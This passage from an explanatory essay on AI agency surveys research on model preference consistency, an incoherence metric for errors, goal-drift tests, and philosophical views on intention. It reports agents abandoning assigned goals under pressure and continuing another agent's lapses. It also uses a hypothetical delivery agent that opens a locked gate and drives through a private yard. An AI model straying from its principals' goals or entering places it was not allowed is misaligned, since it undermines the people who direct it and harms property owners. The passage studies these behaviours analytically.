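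Researchers have also asked whether models' preferences are consistent. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has circular preferences, which no ranking fits. Such circles became rarer as models grew more capable, and in the largest models they made up less than 1% of cases. But Ariba Khan and colleagues (2025) found that models' expressed preferences changed a good deal with the format of the question. Consistent answers to one kind of question may therefore be weak evidence of what a model would choose in another setting, or of what it would do if it could act.

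A 2026 study by Alexander Hägele and colleagues looked at mistakes instead. If a model makes the same mistake every time, it could be pursuing the wrong aim. If its mistakes point in all directions, it is hard to see any aim in them. They measured this as the share of the error that comes from variation between attempts:

Incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose a robot should stop at number 12. If it always stops at 16, its incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variation, is 0. If it stops at 8 half the time and at 16 the other half, its incoherence is 1, because its average is right and all the error is variation. If it alternates between 14 and 18, its average is off by 4, which is 16 when squared, and its variance is 4, so its incoherence is 4 ÷ (16 + 4) = 0.2. Across the models tested, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting,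 and larger models were sometimes more incoherent than smaller ones. But a low score doesn't prove that a system has an aim, since a robot with a faulty distance counter could also stop at 16 every time.

Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) used a simulated trading job to test something like the lasting commitment in Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention. They gave agents a goal, then pressured them to pursue others. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model strayed from it to some degree. In 2026, Achyutha Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, which mostly resisted the pressure. But many strayed when they had to continue a record in which a weaker agent had already done so.

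In that last result, the newer models still had the instruction and could follow it when they started from the beginning. But when the record contained someone else's lapses, many of them kept lapsing in the same way, as if the record showed what sort of agent they were. The courier, by contrast, might take over a lazy colleague's round and still try to deliver the parcels. However, the record presented the lapses as the model's own, and people also find it harder to keep a resolution they have already broken.

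Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson (2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine to run over a very long period. Some runs made good profits, but every model also had runs in which the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in strange loops from which it seldom recovered. The models date from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how long a current agent can keep going. They do show that doing each step well is different from keeping track of what the steps are for. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) makes the same distinction in theory, noting that a model can reason fluently without lasting commitments.

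### Degrees and thresholds

Such uneven results suggest that "Is it an agent?" may be too coarse a question. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes that agency has five dimensions, each a matter of degree: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A pocket calculator has almost no goal-directedness, because supposing that it wants the right answer doesn't help us predict what it will do. A chess program plans far ahead but can affect only a board. The language agent in the delivery robot would be fairly able to affect the world but less autonomous, since it works on the company's instructions. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, similarly write of AI systems that exercise "some degree of agency".

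Dung's approach makes it easier to compare systems and to see what has changed when one improves, but it doesn't specify how much of each dimension is enough for intentions. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil try to set a threshold. They count a system as an agent only if its history, its repertoire of abilities and its surroundings always influence its actions and goals, and those actions and goals influence them in turn.

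In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) also use thresholds, the three conditions that Barandiaran set out with Di Paolo and Rohde in 2009. In their view, a language model is not an individual in the required sense, because its activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. It also doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and it partly fails the remaining condition because it is not the lasting source of its interactions. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and compare it to an automaton for conversation. But they argue that when people write or think with such a system, the result can come closer to intentional agency than the use of any earlier tool.

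Their verdict is about language models, and a language agent comes closer to meeting some of their conditions. What the delivery agent does today changes its file, which affects what it does tomorrow. It can also initiate actions, such as messaging a customer before anyone asks. But the company keeps it running and decides what counts as success, so it still fails the conditions on individuality and norms. Ferreira instead defines autonomy by whether someone holds an authorisation over the system that they can revoke. On this definition, a program that plays games against itself is autonomous, although engineers chose the game. The distinction is sensible for deciding who is answerable, but it isn't a test of intention, because the courier has intentions even though her employer can cancel her delivery.

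### Four verdicts on one agent

The table applies the four positions to the delivery robot's language agent, which reads unfamiliar notices, keeps a file, changes its route and tells customers about delays.

| Position | Verdict | Ground | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on meaning is enough | Probably has states of its own about bridges; whether it has aims of its own is less clear | Training probably gave its states control because of what they indicated | Finding that its states follow wording alone, however often the wording misleads |
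| Aboutness needs consciousness | Has only borrowed meaning, so it doesn't really intend anything | Nobody has shown that it experiences anything | Good evidence that it has experiences and that they guide its route |
| Aboutness needs self-maintenance | Not an agent | It doesn't produce itself, and the company sets its standards | A version that had to keep rebuilding itself and chose deliveries to that end |
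| Agency is the best explanation | An agent, as far as its behaviour is coherent | Beliefs and desires predict what it does across many situations | Predictions that fail on new wordings or long tasks, or a simple mechanism that predicts as well |

Nearly all the measurements bear on the last row. A devaluation test or a trading simulation could give a follower of Dennett good reason to change their mind, and List's view that such questions are largely empirical fits that position well. The tests also matter to defenders of acting on meaning, who must accept guidance and commitment as conditions once they admit that meaning can cause a climber's hand to slip. Searle could accept every result and keep his verdict, as could Barandiaran and Almendros. Better behavioural tests will therefore narrow the disagreement about what agents can do, but they will not bring these two positions closer to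 the others.

### Explaining incidents by motives

In 2026, investigators of incidents involving AI agents explained some of the agents' actions by their motives. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest caution, because people see motives very readily. In a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched triangles and a circle moving on a screen and described a story of pursuit, conflict and fear. The tendency is harder to resist when an agent writes fluent English about its plans. Freire and colleagues prefer to call such systems agentic tools, meaning that they pursue goals someone specified and act with some independence. The term does not imply that the systems have intentions like ours.

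An explanation by motive can still be a claim about causes. Suppose the delivery agent opens a locked gate and drives through a private yard, and an investigator concludes that it did so in order to arrive on time. This implies that it would have stayed on the road if the road had been just as quick, and that it would have taken another shortcut if there had been one. The investigator can restore the agent's file to its state before the incident, change one thing and run it again. If the agent leaves the gate shut whenever opening it would save no time, that is evidence for the explanation. The explanation requires something in the system to represent arriving on time and to guide what the agent does, but it doesn't require the agent to have experiences or a metabolism.

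Opening the gate may not require a full intention. The agent might open it in three runs out of ten and wait on the road in the other seven. The aim of being punctual could explain those three runs, but the agent would have no commitment to punctuality that lasted from one run to the next. Training might also have rewarded quick routes so often that the agent takes them whatever the time, like the rat that had earned 500 pellets. To find out, the investigator could tell the agent that the parcel is no longer urgent. If the agent was trying to be punctual, it should now leave the gate alone. If it drives through anyway, a new instruction won't be enough, and the engineers will have to retrain it.
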